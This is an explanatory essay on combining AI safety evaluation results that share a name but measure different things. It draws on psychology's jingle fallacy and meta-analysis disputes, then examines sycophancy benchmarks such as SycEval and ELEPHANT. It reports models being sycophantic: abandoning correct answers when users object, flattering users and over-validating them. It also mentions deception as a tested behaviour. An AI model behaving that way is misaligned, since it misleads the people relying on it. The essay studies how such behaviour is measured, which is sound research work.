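# Combining AI safety results that share a name but measure different things

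## What it takes for two results to be about the same thing

Developers and academic researchers test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for undesirable behaviors as well as for skills. These behaviors include sycophancy, which loosely means agreeing with, praising or deferring to users too much, and deception, which loosely means producing misleading outputs. Different research groups build different tests, and other people then gather the results in literature reviews, meta-analyses (which pool the numbers from many studies statistically), charts of progress, and the model cards that developers publish with a new model to report its tests and risks. They often group the results by the name of the behavior, which leads to claims like "technique T reduces sycophancy across models".

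Two groups could both report that a training method, T, lowers the rate of sycophancy, even though their tests measure different behaviors. Suppose they use two tests, which are invented here but plausible. In the pushback test, one group asks a model factual questions, objects to its correct answers with something like "I don't think that's right", and counts how often the model abandons them. In the story test, the other group gives the model mediocre short stories, presents each as the user's own work, and has a judge model (a second language model that scores the first one's outputs) count how often the feedback is more flattering than the story deserves. A model could easily stand by its answer about the capital of Australia and still gush over a bad story, and training it to stick to its answers might not reduce the gushing. The shared name therefore doesn't show that the two results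 are about the same thing.

### From a worry to a percentage

The pushback test grew out of a vague worry that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Turning that worry into a number takes several choices, and much of the vocabulary of measurement theory consists of names for those choices.

The *construct* is the property that researchers want to measure, not the score the test gives. "Telling people what they want to hear" is too broad to be a construct, since it includes flattery, caving under pressure and slanting political answers to suit the listener. Suppose the researchers choose a model's tendency to give up a correct answer because the user disagrees. They can observe only replies, not the tendency itself, so they choose an observable behaviour and a scoring rule to stand in for it. That choice is the *operationalization*. In this case, they ask a general-knowledge question,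 object once, politely and without giving a reason, and count a failure if the next reply endorses a different answer. The concrete test, with its 200 questions, exact wording of the objection and scoring rule, is a *measure*, and a published measure is a benchmark. When the researchers run it on one model, the model answers all 200 questions correctly and then abandons 30 of the answers, so they report a failure rate of 15%.

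The *estimand* is the exact quantity that the 15% estimates. Defining it means specifying which behaviour is counted, in which models, under which conditions, and how. Here it is roughly the probability that this model, at these settings, drops a correct answer to a general-knowledge question of this kind after one polite objection without an argument, with one run per question. If the researchers object twice instead of once, or replace the trivia with medical questions, they have a different estimand, but the headline could still be "sycophancy: 15%" because headlines leave out these details.

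*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same steps for safety tests of AI systems, and argues that the same reasoning extends to other kinds of evaluation. It distinguishes two failures: researchers may measure their chosen quantity badly, or they may measure it well but have chosen an unsuitable one. For example, if bad behaviour were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus", it could be scored almost without error, but the scores would have nothing to do with safety. The paper says that researchers often skip the definition and go straight from a word like "safety" to a dataset and a table of scores. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, supports this criticism more broadly. It found that definitions of the concept being tested were often missing or contested. About half of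 the articles discussed the validity of their benchmark, but nearly all the articles had at least one weakness.

Defining sycophancy as whatever a sycophancy test scores doesn't help anyone combine results. If the score defines the construct, then the pushback test and the story test measure different constructs by definition, and there is no reason to group their results. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* describes how psychology came to define its constructs this way, by their measurable stand-ins, which invites circular reasoning and has produced many different definitions for the same terms. The terms mostly come from everyday language, where they were never precise. *The jingle jangle fallacy in digital well-being research is hindering scientific progress* gives the example of "excessive technology use", which means long hours online to some people and compulsive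 use to others.

### The jingle fallacy

Psychologists use the term *jingle fallacy* for the mistake of assuming that two measures capture the same construct because they have the same name. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace it to page 14 of a 1904 book on mental measurement by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike. The opposite mistake, the *jangle fallacy*, is assuming that two measures capture different constructs because their names differ. Hanfstingl and colleagues credit it to Truman Kelley's 1927 discussion of "intelligence" and "achievement".

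*The Rasch Model derived from E.L. Thorndike's (1904) Criteria* (Linacre, 2000) reprints a passage in which Thorndike objects to adding up unlike things. Dr. Joseph Rice had tested the spelling of 18,000 children with a list of 50 words, each counted equally. In a group of about 120 children, Thorndike found that 30 misspelled "certainly" and only one misspelled "because", so any result that treated the two words as equal was inaccurate. This problem is milder than the jingle fallacy, because both words do test spelling. But Thorndike's rule covers both cases: two things should be called equal only if one can be exchanged for the other "without making any difference to the issue involved". Applying the rule to the evidence for technique T means asking whether the claim about T would stay the same if someone swapped the pushback test for the story test.

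In psychology, measures with the same name fail this kind of check fairly often. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* describes two personality measures called "orderliness", one with the item "I do unexpected things" and the other with "I can never find anything". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would score very differently on the two. *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes* reports that one database of psychological tests contains 15 different tests named "job satisfaction scale" and 19 named "theory of planned behavior questionnaire".

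A shared name doesn't prove agreement or disagreement, and some of those 19 may agree very well. Two widely used reading tests both have a part called "reading comprehension", and *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* reports that people's scores on the two parts correlated at 0.21 in one study and 0.15 in another, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.21 means that the scores share about 4% of their variance. The readers in these studies ranged only from average to very skilled, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations, so the tests probably agree somewhat better in the general population. Even so, anyone who averaged the two scores as "reading comprehension" would need to justify it.

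It may seem odd that a mistake with such an old name is still so common. *Beyond redundancy* offers a plausible reason, which is that psychologists have worried much more about jangle, because standard statistical tools are good at finding redundant measures. Hanfstingl and colleagues add that ordinary reviews and meta-analyses detect neither fallacy. There are statistical checks on whether same-named tests agree (convergent validity) and differently named ones come apart (discriminant validity), but for AI benchmarks they need the scores of many models on many tests, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out. Without such checks, results can seem to pile up when they don't. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 papers that use numerical representations of text to measure social properties, and found only one that fully checked its measure against an independent one.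 Two papers on "bias", it warns, could be tracking different mixtures of things. (It calls this a jangle fallacy. By the usual definitions it is jingle, so even the names of the fallacies aren't safe.)

### Comparable quantities and valid numbers

What would entitle someone to put two results together, then? Chouldechova and colleagues give a two-part condition for comparing two rates, and they present the parts as jointly sufficient:

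1. *Conceptual coherence.* The quantities that the two rates estimate must be ones that it makes sense to compare, given the claim at stake.
2. *Measurement validity.* Each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

They explain the condition with an imaginary drug trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, against 40% of those on the standard one. That is indisputable as a description of these patients. Saying that the treatment would do the same for other patients is an inference, which requires statistics. Calling the treatment better is an evaluation, which requires a further argument that three-year survival is what matters, rather than side effects or cost. Suppose instead that the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Everyone would reject the comparison, and a larger trial would not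 fix it, because confidence intervals and significance tests address sampling error, not a mismatch in what the two numbers estimate.

A competent medical team would not make that mistake, but it is easy to make in AI testing because the percentages don't come with labels like "two-year" and "three-year". The claim that T reduces sycophancy across models contains the same three steps as the drug trial. "T lowered the score on this test in these four models" is a description. "Across models" is an inference to models that nobody tested, and a weak one if all four came from the same developer. "Reduces sycophancy" is an evaluation, and it depends on the test measuring something that deserves the name.

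Measurement validity can fail even when both groups intend to measure the same estimand. Suppose the pushback test's answer key is wrong on some questions, so the user's objection is right. A model that changes its answer on those questions is accepting a correction, but the test counts the change as sycophancy. A judge model can also reduce validity if it makes more errors on one model's replies than on another's.

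### One per cent or sixty-three

Two results can also have different estimands when the construct, prompts and judge are identical, because the testers count failures differently. Suppose a behaviour appears in 1% of runs on every prompt. A tester who counts runs will report 1%. Another tester runs each prompt 100 times and counts the prompt as a failure if any run shows the behaviour. If the runs are independent, this tester will report about 63%, because the probability that at least one of 100 runs shows the behaviour is 1 − 0.99^100.

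A behaviour with probability p per run appears at least once in K runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which one method got one try per prompt and the other got 392. A behaviour with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 392 tries.

Both ways of counting are valid. The per-run figure shows how often ordinary users will meet the behaviour, while the any-of-100 figure is more useful to someone who fears a behaviour that only has to happen once. Listing both in a table as "rate of deception" is misleading because they measure different things.

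Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the behaviour is spread over the prompts. Suppose a model shows the behaviour every time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Its per-run rate is 1%, the same as before, but its any-of-100 rate is also 1%. An average of 1% per run is therefore compatible with an any-of-100 rate anywhere from 1% to 63%. The two measures can also rank models differently. A model with a steady 0.5% chance on every prompt has half the per-run rate of the first model, but its any-of-100 rate is 39% rather than 1%.

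Something close to this happened when Chouldechova and colleagues tested two versions of Meta's Llama 2. As they made the models' sampling more random, the single-run rate of the unwanted behaviour stayed around 20%, except at the most random settings, while the share of prompts that produced it at least once in 49 runs rose. More prompts had gone from practically no chance of a failure to a small one, and even a small chance per run can make a failure likely over 49 runs. A reviewer cannot correct for this from the published percentages without the results of the individual runs, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave unclear even how they computed the rate.

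### Listing, averaging and drawing a trend

How much all this matters depends on what someone does with the results.

Listing results side by side assumes the least. Each result can keep its own estimand, as long as whoever makes the list records it. Hanfstingl and colleagues describe one such format, the harvest plot, which shows studies by design, quality and kind of outcome without pooling them, so it can include studies that report no usable effect estimate. But a reader who uses the list to find the best model is comparing results, and the two-part condition then applies.

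Averaging assumes more. The numbers must estimate one quantity, or quantities so closely related that someone has a use for their mean. Say T cuts caving on the pushback test from 40% to 20% and leaves flattery on the story test at 30%. The average drop is 10 percentage points, although caving fell by 20 points and flattery didn't change. If the literature contains three pushback tests and one story test with these same results, the average drop is 15 points, and with the proportions reversed it is 5. T's effect on each behaviour is the same in every case. The average changes only because researchers run one test more often than the other, and pushback tests are probably cheaper to run. Statisticians can convert results to a common scale (an effect size) and estimate how much the true effects vary between studies (heterogeneity), but flattery and caving are still different behaviours after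 the conversion.

A trend line needs a measure that stays the same over time, or at least doesn't change in ways that push the scores steadily up or down. A test with a constant bias can still show a real decline, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy will still show whether its owner is losing weight. But a bias that drifts makes the trend unreliable. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* documents how freely psychologists drop, add and reword items, or change how they add up the score, while keeping the instrument's name. A developer who did the same could report a 63% deception rate one year by counting prompts with any failure in 100 runs, and a 1% rate the next year by counting individual runs, even if the model had not changed.

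## Psychology's dispute over averaging unlike studies

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s over whether to average results as different as caving and flattery. The argument began with psychotherapy. In 1952 Hans Eysenck, a psychologist at the University of London, reviewed several studies and concluded that psychotherapy was worthless and that the patients who seemed to benefit would have recovered anyway. The American statistician Gene Glass thought the review was incompetent, he recalls in *Contentious Exchange With Hans Eysenck Regarding Psychotherapy's Effectiveness* (2023), so he and his colleague Mary Lee Smith decided to do a proper one.

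*Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies* (Smith and Glass, 1977) analysed 375 studies that compared people in therapy with an untreated group or with people in a different therapy. The studies measured different outcomes, including anxiety, self-esteem, school grades, and spells in hospital or prison. Smith and Glass turned the results into 833 numbers on a common scale and averaged them. They concluded that the average client ended up better off than 75% of untreated people.

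### Anxiety and grades on one scale

To average a fall in anxiety with a rise in grades, Smith and Glass needed a scale that could hold both. They took the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups, and divided it by the standard deviation of the untreated group, which measures how much people's scores ordinarily vary:

effect size = (mean of treated group − mean of control group) / standard deviation of control group

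This is a standardised mean difference. Cohen's d, the version that most psychologists now report, usually divides by a standard deviation pooled from both groups. If therapy improves scores on an anxiety questionnaire by 10 points and the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 0.5. If therapy also raises students' grade averages by 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6, that effect size is 0.5 too.

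Dividing by the standard deviation puts different outcomes on one scale. It removes the questionnaire points and the grade points, but one 0.5 is still a change in anxiety and the other is still a change in grades. They share only their size relative to the ordinary spread between people on each measure, which is twice as large as the change. That spread also depends on who takes part, so the same 10-point improvement would count as 1.0 in a group whose anxiety scores varied half as much.

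Smith and Glass's average effect size was 0.68. They knew that mixing outcomes would need a defence, and they gave four reasons for it:

1. All the outcomes have something to do with well-being.
2. A senator deciding on a research budget might reasonably ask what effect therapy has on anything at all.
3. The original researchers had already judged what would count as improvement for their clients, and a reviewer can adopt those judgments.
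4. Every effect size kept a label for its type of outcome, so anyone could still compare the types.

The first reason is a claim about a construct, which Smith and Glass presented as obvious and did not test. The labels were more useful, because the effects varied widely by outcome. They averaged about 1.0 for fear and anxiety and 0.9 for self-esteem, but only 0.6 for "adjustment", which often meant staying out of hospital or prison. They were smaller still for achievement at school or work, so the overall average of 0.68 was too high an estimate of how much therapy would improve someone's grades.

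### Garbage, apples and oranges

Eysenck replied the next year with *An Exercise in Mega-Silliness*, a letter to the same journal. He accused Smith and Glass of feeding good and bad studies alike into a computer, and reminded them of the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". He also complained that the studies were "dissimilar with respect to nearly all the vital parameters". Smith and Glass had themselves found that the effect tended to be larger when the outcome measure was more subjective, and Eysenck thought this alone was enough to invalidate their statistics.

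Glass and Smith replied that they had recorded how subjective each measure was and allowed for it in their regressions. They also argued that anyone can check whether weak designs produce different results. In their collection, studies that assigned clients to groups at random got practically the same results as studies that assigned them by matching. This is a good answer to the complaint about quality, because it tests whether weak designs change the results instead of assuming that they do. It doesn't help much with the complaint about dissimilarity, because studies of grades and studies of anxiety measure different things however well they are designed.

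Other critics repeated that second complaint, which became known as the apples-and-oranges problem. Glass and Kliegl (1983), in *An Apology for Research Integration in the Study of Psychotherapy*, answered it by distinguishing practical from theoretical commensurability. They argued that an average over unlike outcomes can inform a decision about paying for therapy but is dubious evidence for or against any theory of human behaviour. They admitted that a 1980 book by Smith, Glass and Thomas Miller had moved from practical conclusions to theoretical ones by suggesting that the distinctions between schools of therapy might not be important. By the same reasoning, an average over sycophancy tests might help someone choose between chatbots without showing that technique T acts on a single tendency called sycophancy.

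The best-known reply is a joke by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, another early meta-analyst. Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2009), in *When Does it Make Sense to Perform a Meta-Analysis?*, recount that when someone asked Rosenthal about combining apples and oranges, he answered that it makes sense if the goal is a fruit salad. His answer makes combining studies conditional on the goal, though people tend to quote it as permission. Borenstein and colleagues apply it to a teaching method tested on both verbal and mathematical skills, where pooling the results makes sense for a question about performance in general but not for one about verbal skills.

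In an interview, Glass (2023) went further, arguing that demanding identical studies is self-defeating because they would have identical findings and nobody would need to combine them. That isn't quite right, since the results of two runs of the same experiment with different participants will differ by chance, and averaging them gives a more precise answer. His more substantial point was that whether apples and oranges differ in some respect is an empirical question, so a meta-analyst should compare the results for each and average them if they turn out much the same.

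### How a modern meta-analysis works

Meta-analysts still begin by converting each study's result into an effect size, but they usually give more weight to the more precise studies. Each effect size contains sampling error, because a different set of participants would have produced a somewhat different number. If v is the variance of that error, the simplest weight is 1/v. For a study with two groups of 200 people, v is about 0.01, so the weight is 100. With two groups of 20, v is about 0.1, so the weight is 10. If the large study found an effect of 0.2 and the small one found 0.8, the weighted average is (100 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8) / 110, or about 0.25, compared with an unweighted average of 0.5.

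These weights are appropriate when every study estimates the same true effect and the results differ only by chance. The *random-effects model* allows the true effect to vary from study to study. The analyst calculates how much the results vary beyond what sampling error can explain. This excess is the *between-study variance*, written τ² (tau squared), and it is the usual measure of heterogeneity. Each study's weight then becomes 1/(v + τ²). If τ² is 0.09, the large study's weight falls from 100 to 10 and the small one's from 10 to about 5, and their average rises to 0.41. As τ² grows, the weights become more equal, so the average depends more on how many studies of each sort are included.

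The model also gives a *prediction interval*, the range in which the true effect in a new, comparable study would probably fall. The confidence interval around the average, by contrast, keeps shrinking as studies accumulate. A τ² of 0.09 means the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. If they follow a bell curve around an average of 0.4, about 95% of them lie between −0.2 and 1.0, and further studies won't narrow that range.

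This procedure doesn't require anyone to check that the studies measured the same thing. The formulas will produce an average, a τ² and a prediction interval from any list of effect sizes and their variances.

### The average effect of a nudge

A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example by making one option the default, without removing any options. In a PNAS meta-analysis, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges from about 200 studies and reported an average of d = 0.43. They also reported averages by technique and by subject, such as 0.29 for reminders and 0.65 for nudges about food.

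In *Meaningless Means*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) asked what an average of unlike studies estimates. They imagined a meta-analysis of "the effect" of walking, which can bring people closer to the kitchen, burn some calories, or take them off a cliff. A researcher could measure all of these, convert them to Cohen's d and announce that the average effect of walking is 0.43. Simonsohn and colleagues doubt that the average effect of nudging is any more informative, but they accept averaging studies with identical manipulations and measures.

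In a second post on their blog, Data Colada, they looked up the studies with the most extreme results. The largest effect among the food nudges, d = 3.08, came from a university cafeteria where researchers secretly made the pasta portions 50% bigger on some days, and customers ate more pasta when they were served more. The smallest, d = −0.24, came from an online experiment with an imaginary restaurant menu, in which participants chose vegetarian dishes less often when those dishes had their own section. If these were the only two studies, the average effect would be 1.42, which describes neither of them. The minus sign is also debatable, since the menu researchers had expected the separate section to put people off. Barbara Rolls, who ran the pasta study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudging.

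Simonsohn and colleagues chose these two studies for being extreme, so they can't show how different a typical pair is. But both studies were in the food category, so sorting the nudges by subject had not separated them.

Other critics disputed the size of the average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for the tendency of positive results to be published more often, and found no evidence that any effect remained. Simonsohn and colleagues considered the corrected average just as meaningless as the original. In their reply to Maier and colleagues, they distinguished a heterogeneous mean from a meaningless one. The heights of a family's members in inches vary, but their mean is meaningful. If three structures are two storeys high, two metres high and twice the height of Taylor Swift, their average height is 2 with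 a standard deviation of zero, but that average is meaningless because each height is in a different unit.

This exposes a gap in Glass's test. Comparing the results for apples and oranges shows whether the numbers differ, but it can't show whether they measure the same thing. If T lowered both caving and flattery by exactly 20 points, τ² would be zero even though the two behaviours are different. Averaging the results would do little harm, because the average would be correct for each behaviour. The mistake would be to treat the agreement as proof of a single construct and expect another 20-point drop on a third, untried test of "sycophancy".

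### What meta-analysts say in reply

Meta-analysts can defend combining unlike studies by citing *moderator analysis*, which groups the studies by some characteristic and compares the groups, as Mertens and colleagues did. In *Criticisms of Meta-Analysis*, Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2009) describe a treatment that works well for acute symptoms and does nothing for chronic ones. The overall average would be wrong for both kinds of patient, but an analyst could discover the difference only with data on both.

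That is an advantage only if someone has recorded the characteristic that matters. A reviewer who has filed caving and flattery together under "sycophancy" cannot separate them in the analysis. Subgroups can also be as mixed as the full set of studies. A later Data Colada post examined the "environment" category of another nudging meta-analysis and found that it covered "no junk mail" stickers, a carbon fee for economists flying to a conference, and organic bananas.

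Another reply is that nobody should report the average on its own. Borenstein and colleagues say that when effects vary a great deal, attention should move from the average to the variation. For example, *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, a 2026 review, pooled 37 studies of nudges that prompt clinicians to talk with patients about what they want from their care. The nudges multiplied the odds of such a conversation by 4.17 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.77 to 6.26, but the prediction interval ran from 0.37 to 46.74. The average effect is clearly positive, but in a new setting a nudge of this general kind might cut the odds by more than half or multiply them by more than forty.

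Even Glass now takes a similar view of education research. He said in the interview that if one study of peer tutoring finds a large benefit and the next finds none, the lesson is that tutoring can be done well or badly, not that its average benefit is 0.60. He thinks meta-analysis has done better in medicine because 10 mg of a drug is the same treatment everywhere, whereas educational interventions with the same label vary from place to place. Studies that share a label can therefore differ in the treatment they test as well as in the outcome they measure.

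The remaining defence is that a broad average can answer a broad question. Borenstein and colleagues suggest thinking of a meta-analysis as a question about fruit, which both apples and oranges help answer. In *Complementary Meta-Analytic Methods for the Quantitative Review of Research*, Figueredo, Black and Scott (2013) likewise accept a grand mean over distinct populations of studies, as long as the analyst reports the spread around it.

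Some questions are broad enough to justify averaging unlike studies. In a meta-analysis in *Econometrica*, economists asked whether academic papers report larger effects from nudges than government nudge units achieve. They found average effects of 8.7 and 1.4 percentage points, respectively, and attributed the gap largely to publication bias. After Data Colada pointed out invalid results among the academic studies, the economists dropped the problematic ones, and the academic average fell to 6.4, still far above 1.4. The comparison is informative about the two bodies of evidence, even if neither average predicts what a particular nudge will do.

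An average effect "on anything" answers the question from Smith and Glass's senator only if the studies cover outcomes roughly in proportion to how much the senator cares about each one. Researchers choose outcomes for other reasons, including how easy they are to measure.

### When the mix of studies decides the answer

With caving and flattery, the mix of studies affected only the size of the average drop, but the mix can also change a drop into a rise. Suppose two behaviours, A and B, go by the same name, and a technique lowers A by 20 percentage points and raises B by 10 in every study. If the literature contains eight studies of A and two of B, the average change is (8 × −20 + 2 × 10) / 10 = −14, and a reviewer will report that the technique reduces the behaviour by 14 points. With two studies of A and eight of B, the average is (2 × −20 + 8 × 10) / 10 = +4, and the technique appears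 to make the behaviour worse. The average is zero when a third of the studies measure A.

More data would not correct this. If every study were large enough to make sampling error negligible, a random-effects analysis of eight A-studies and two B-studies would give a 95% confidence interval for the average of roughly −22 to −6, which most readers would take as solid evidence of a reduction. A hundred studies in the same proportions would narrow the interval to about −16 to −12. The estimate of the average would become more precise, but no study would have found that average, since each found either −20 or +10.

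Reporting the heterogeneity helps somewhat. The prediction interval for the ten studies runs from about −45 to +17, so readers can see that the technique might backfire. But the calculation assumes that the true effects form a bell curve around −14, when they form two clusters with nothing between them. A plain list of the ten results would show both clusters, as would a moderator analysis if the reviewer had coded A and B separately.

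A milder version of this appears in the psychotherapy data. By 1980 Smith, Glass and Miller had expanded the collection to 475 studies and about 1,760 effect sizes, with an average of 0.85. Glass and Kliegl report the averages at five levels of reactivity, meaning how easily the therapist's or client's wishes could influence the measure. The average effect was 0.55 at the lowest level, which included skin responses and grades, and 1.19 at the highest, which included therapists' own ratings of their clients. More than 60% of the effect sizes came from the two most reactive levels. If each level had contributed equally, the overall average would have been about 0.76. Therapy still looks beneficial at every level, but part of the 0.85 reflects researchers' preference for certain kinds of measure. The mix of published sycophancy studies is also uneven.

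### Depression scales with different symptoms

In the example with A and B, a reviewer could solve the problem by separating the two behaviours, but that is harder when each study reports only a total score under a familiar name. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, a count made in 2006 found that psychologists had published more than 280 measures of depression since 1918. In 2017 the psychologist Eiko Fried examined seven commonly used ones and found 52 different symptoms in them. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient* reports that Fried found only a 32% overlap in their content.

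Overlap is usually measured with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of symptoms that two scales share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two scales with 12 symptoms each and six in common score 6/18, or 33%, although half of each scale's symptoms also appear in the other. The score also depends on how finely the symptoms are divided. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* describes a 2025 repeat of Fried's exercise in which a GPT language model grouped the questions into symptoms. The average overlap for adult depression questionnaires was 0.574. The model grouped the 21 questions of the Beck Depression Inventory into 12 symptoms, and scales are more likely to share broad categories than narrow ones. The depression scales overlap more than slightly, but much of their content differs on both Fried's figure and the 2025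 one.

Scales with different questions could still rank patients in the same order if the symptoms tend to come and go together. They do to some extent, but *Depression sum-scores don't add up* reports that total scores on different depression scales are often only moderately correlated. It recommends that researchers use several scales at once and rely only on conclusions that hold across them.

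For a treatment, though, the content of the scale directly affects the measured benefit. Suppose a drug improves sleep and does nothing else. If the questions count equally and the total scores have a similar spread, the drug will seem to relieve depression about three times as much on a ten-question scale with three questions about sleep as on one with a single sleep question. A meta-analyst who pooled the two results would find heterogeneity in the drug's effect on depression and might look for differences between the patients, even though the drug had done the same thing for all of them.

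## Reviews of sycophancy, where two benchmarks disagree about Gemini

In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least sycophantic on another, ELEPHANT. They argue that if sycophancy were a single construct, at least one of the benchmarks would have to be measuring it badly. They explain the disagreement by saying that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours. That is correct, but Gemini's opposite rankings are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

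### Algebra and advice

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. A judge model marked each answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers then objected to each answer, right or wrong. Their objections came in four strengths, starting with a statement that the model was wrong and adding in turn a claim of expertise, an argument, and a made-up citation. They delivered each objection in two ways, after the model's answer in the same conversation and together with the question in a new one. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it changed the answer from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct.

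In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) define social sycophancy as preserving the user's "face" too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole" in which the community had blamed the poster, and 3,777 statements that rest on a doubtful assumption. The test involves no objections, and most of its questions have no right answer. A judge model checked the replies for up to three things: validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting the user's framing.

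For the advice requests and the Reddit posts, a model's score is its rate minus the rate among human replies. The models validated 72% of advice seekers on average and humans validated 22%, which gives an average score of 0.50. Cheng and colleagues also presented 1,591 conflicts from both sides and counted how often a model assured both people that they were not at fault.

The two benchmarks also differ in what counts as a perfect result. A perfect result on ELEPHANT mostly means behaving like the average human respondent. A model can get a perfect score of zero on SycEval by never changing an answer, even if it ignores every valid correction.

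### Which Gemini?

The two benchmarks tested different Gemini models. SycEval (Fanous and colleagues) tested Gemini-1.5-Pro, while ELEPHANT (Cheng and colleagues) tested Gemini-1.5-Flash, a smaller model. An earlier version of the ELEPHANT paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), mistakenly names Flash as the model that scored highest on SycEval. The other models that seem to appear in both papers may not match either. SycEval used the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, and ELEPHANT used the November 2024 release. SycEval identifies its third model only as "Claude-Sonnet", while ELEPHANT specifies Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The papers therefore don't show that any single model took both tests.

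Three models are also very few for comparing rankings, since two unrelated rankings of three models would be exact opposites a sixth of the time by chance. The three models' scores on SycEval were close too, at 62% for Gemini and 57% for the other two.

Gemini's low position on ELEPHANT also needs qualifying. It had the lowest score, or tied for it, on seven of the 11 combinations of dataset and behaviour, but it validated advice seekers slightly more than the average model (0.52 against 0.50). Its good results on the Reddit posts may partly reflect harshness. When Cheng and colleagues made the models give a one-word verdict in the earlier paper, Gemini excused only 18% of the posters whom the community had blamed, the lowest rate of eight models. It also blamed 47% of the posters whom the community had cleared, the highest rate. The newer two-sided test can't rule out harshness, because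 a model that blamed everybody would never clear both sides and would get a perfect score.

### Taking the 58% apart

The headline result of SycEval is that the models were sycophantic in 58.19% of cases. Fanous and colleagues divide this into "progressive" sycophancy, where the model moves from a wrong answer to a right one, and "regressive" sycophancy, where it moves from right to wrong. (The terms are easy to mix up. At one point Ye and colleagues describe the progressive kind as agreeing with an incorrect objection.)

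| Model | All changes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62.47% | 53.22% | 9.25% |
| Claude | 57.44% | 39.13% | 18.31% |
| ChatGPT | 56.71% | 42.32% | 14.40% |
| All three | 58.19% | 43.52% | 14.66% |

Three quarters of the headline sycophancy rate comes from models correcting a mistake. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic of the three models only because these corrections are counted, and it has the lowest rate of changing right answers to wrong ones. If only changes from right to wrong count as sycophancy, Gemini has the lowest rate on both benchmarks.

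Gemini's 9.25% doesn't prove that it was the best at sticking to right answers. The figure is a share of all its replies, including those where its first answer was wrong and it had no right answer to give up. Since 53.22% of its replies corrected a wrong first answer, at most 46.78% can have followed a right one, so Gemini gave up at least about 20% of its right answers. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 25% for ChatGPT and 30% for Claude. The true rates could all be higher, and the three models could rank differently.

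Fanous and colleagues also excluded replies in which a model declined to answer or went off topic. Going by their counts, about 3,260 of Gemini's 8,000 replies remained, compared with about 6,740 of ChatGPT's. Gemini's percentages therefore cover a much smaller share of its replies than ChatGPT's do.

A change from wrong to right arguably counts as sycophancy if the model gives way to every objection, because it is then deferring to the user and deserves no credit when the user happens to be right. But a model like that should also give up right answers when the user is wrong. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) ran SycEval's weakest objection on multiple-choice questions and reported the two directions separately. When the objection named an answer, a small model called Qwen3-4B switched to it 42% of the time if the model had started out wrong and the user was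 right, but only 1% of the time if the model had started out right and the user was wrong. Pooling the two gives a sycophancy rate of about 21%, even though the model almost never gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had rates of 78% and 44%, which looks much more like deference.

In some of SycEval's own corrections, the model can't have copied the user's answer. Gupta and colleagues note that the two weaker objections don't name an alternative answer when they come after the model's reply. A model that gets the right answer after such an objection has presumably checked its work.

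A pooled rate also depends on how often the model's first answers are right. A model that gives up 20% of its right answers and corrects 80% of its wrong ones has a pooled rate of 50% if half its first answers are wrong, but 26% if a tenth are. Improving that much at algebra would roughly halve the model's "sycophancy" without changing how it responds to objections. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the two directions separately for this reason.

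Gupta and colleagues' main criticism is of the prompts' wording. Fanous and colleagues found more sycophancy on algebra when the objection came before the model's answer, and attributed this to the timing. But the weaker objections named an alternative answer only when they came before the model's answer. When Gupta and colleagues included an alternative in both versions, three of their five model set-ups followed the user less when the objection came first. In another experiment, they moved an instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this raised the rate of giving in to the user by 19 percentage points in one model and lowered it by about 8 in another, although the second change could be chance.

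### The same models on several tests

Running the benchmarks on the same models is a better way to find out whether they disagree. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this with three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. It used the right-to-wrong rate from SycEval, an average of four ELEPHANT rates, and an older test by Perez and colleagues that measures how often a model agrees with the user's stated opinion.

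A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then usually train it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After this stage, SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, abandoned 53.4% of its right answers, down from 65.9% for the base model. Its rate of siding with the user's opinion rose from 71.4% to 91.8%, and its ELEPHANT average rose from 41.2% to 76.6%. The first score also fell and the other two rose in both other model families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

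This is much stronger evidence than the reversal over Gemini, because different versions of a model can't explain it. Its weakness is that base models often ramble instead of answering, so part of the fall in caving may come from models learning to hold a conversation. SmolLM3 also abandoned only 24.5% of its right answers after an intermediate stage, so fine-tuning itself made the caving worse. Still, averaging SmolLM3's three changes from the base model would show sycophancy rising by 14 points, even though one of the three behaviours became less common.

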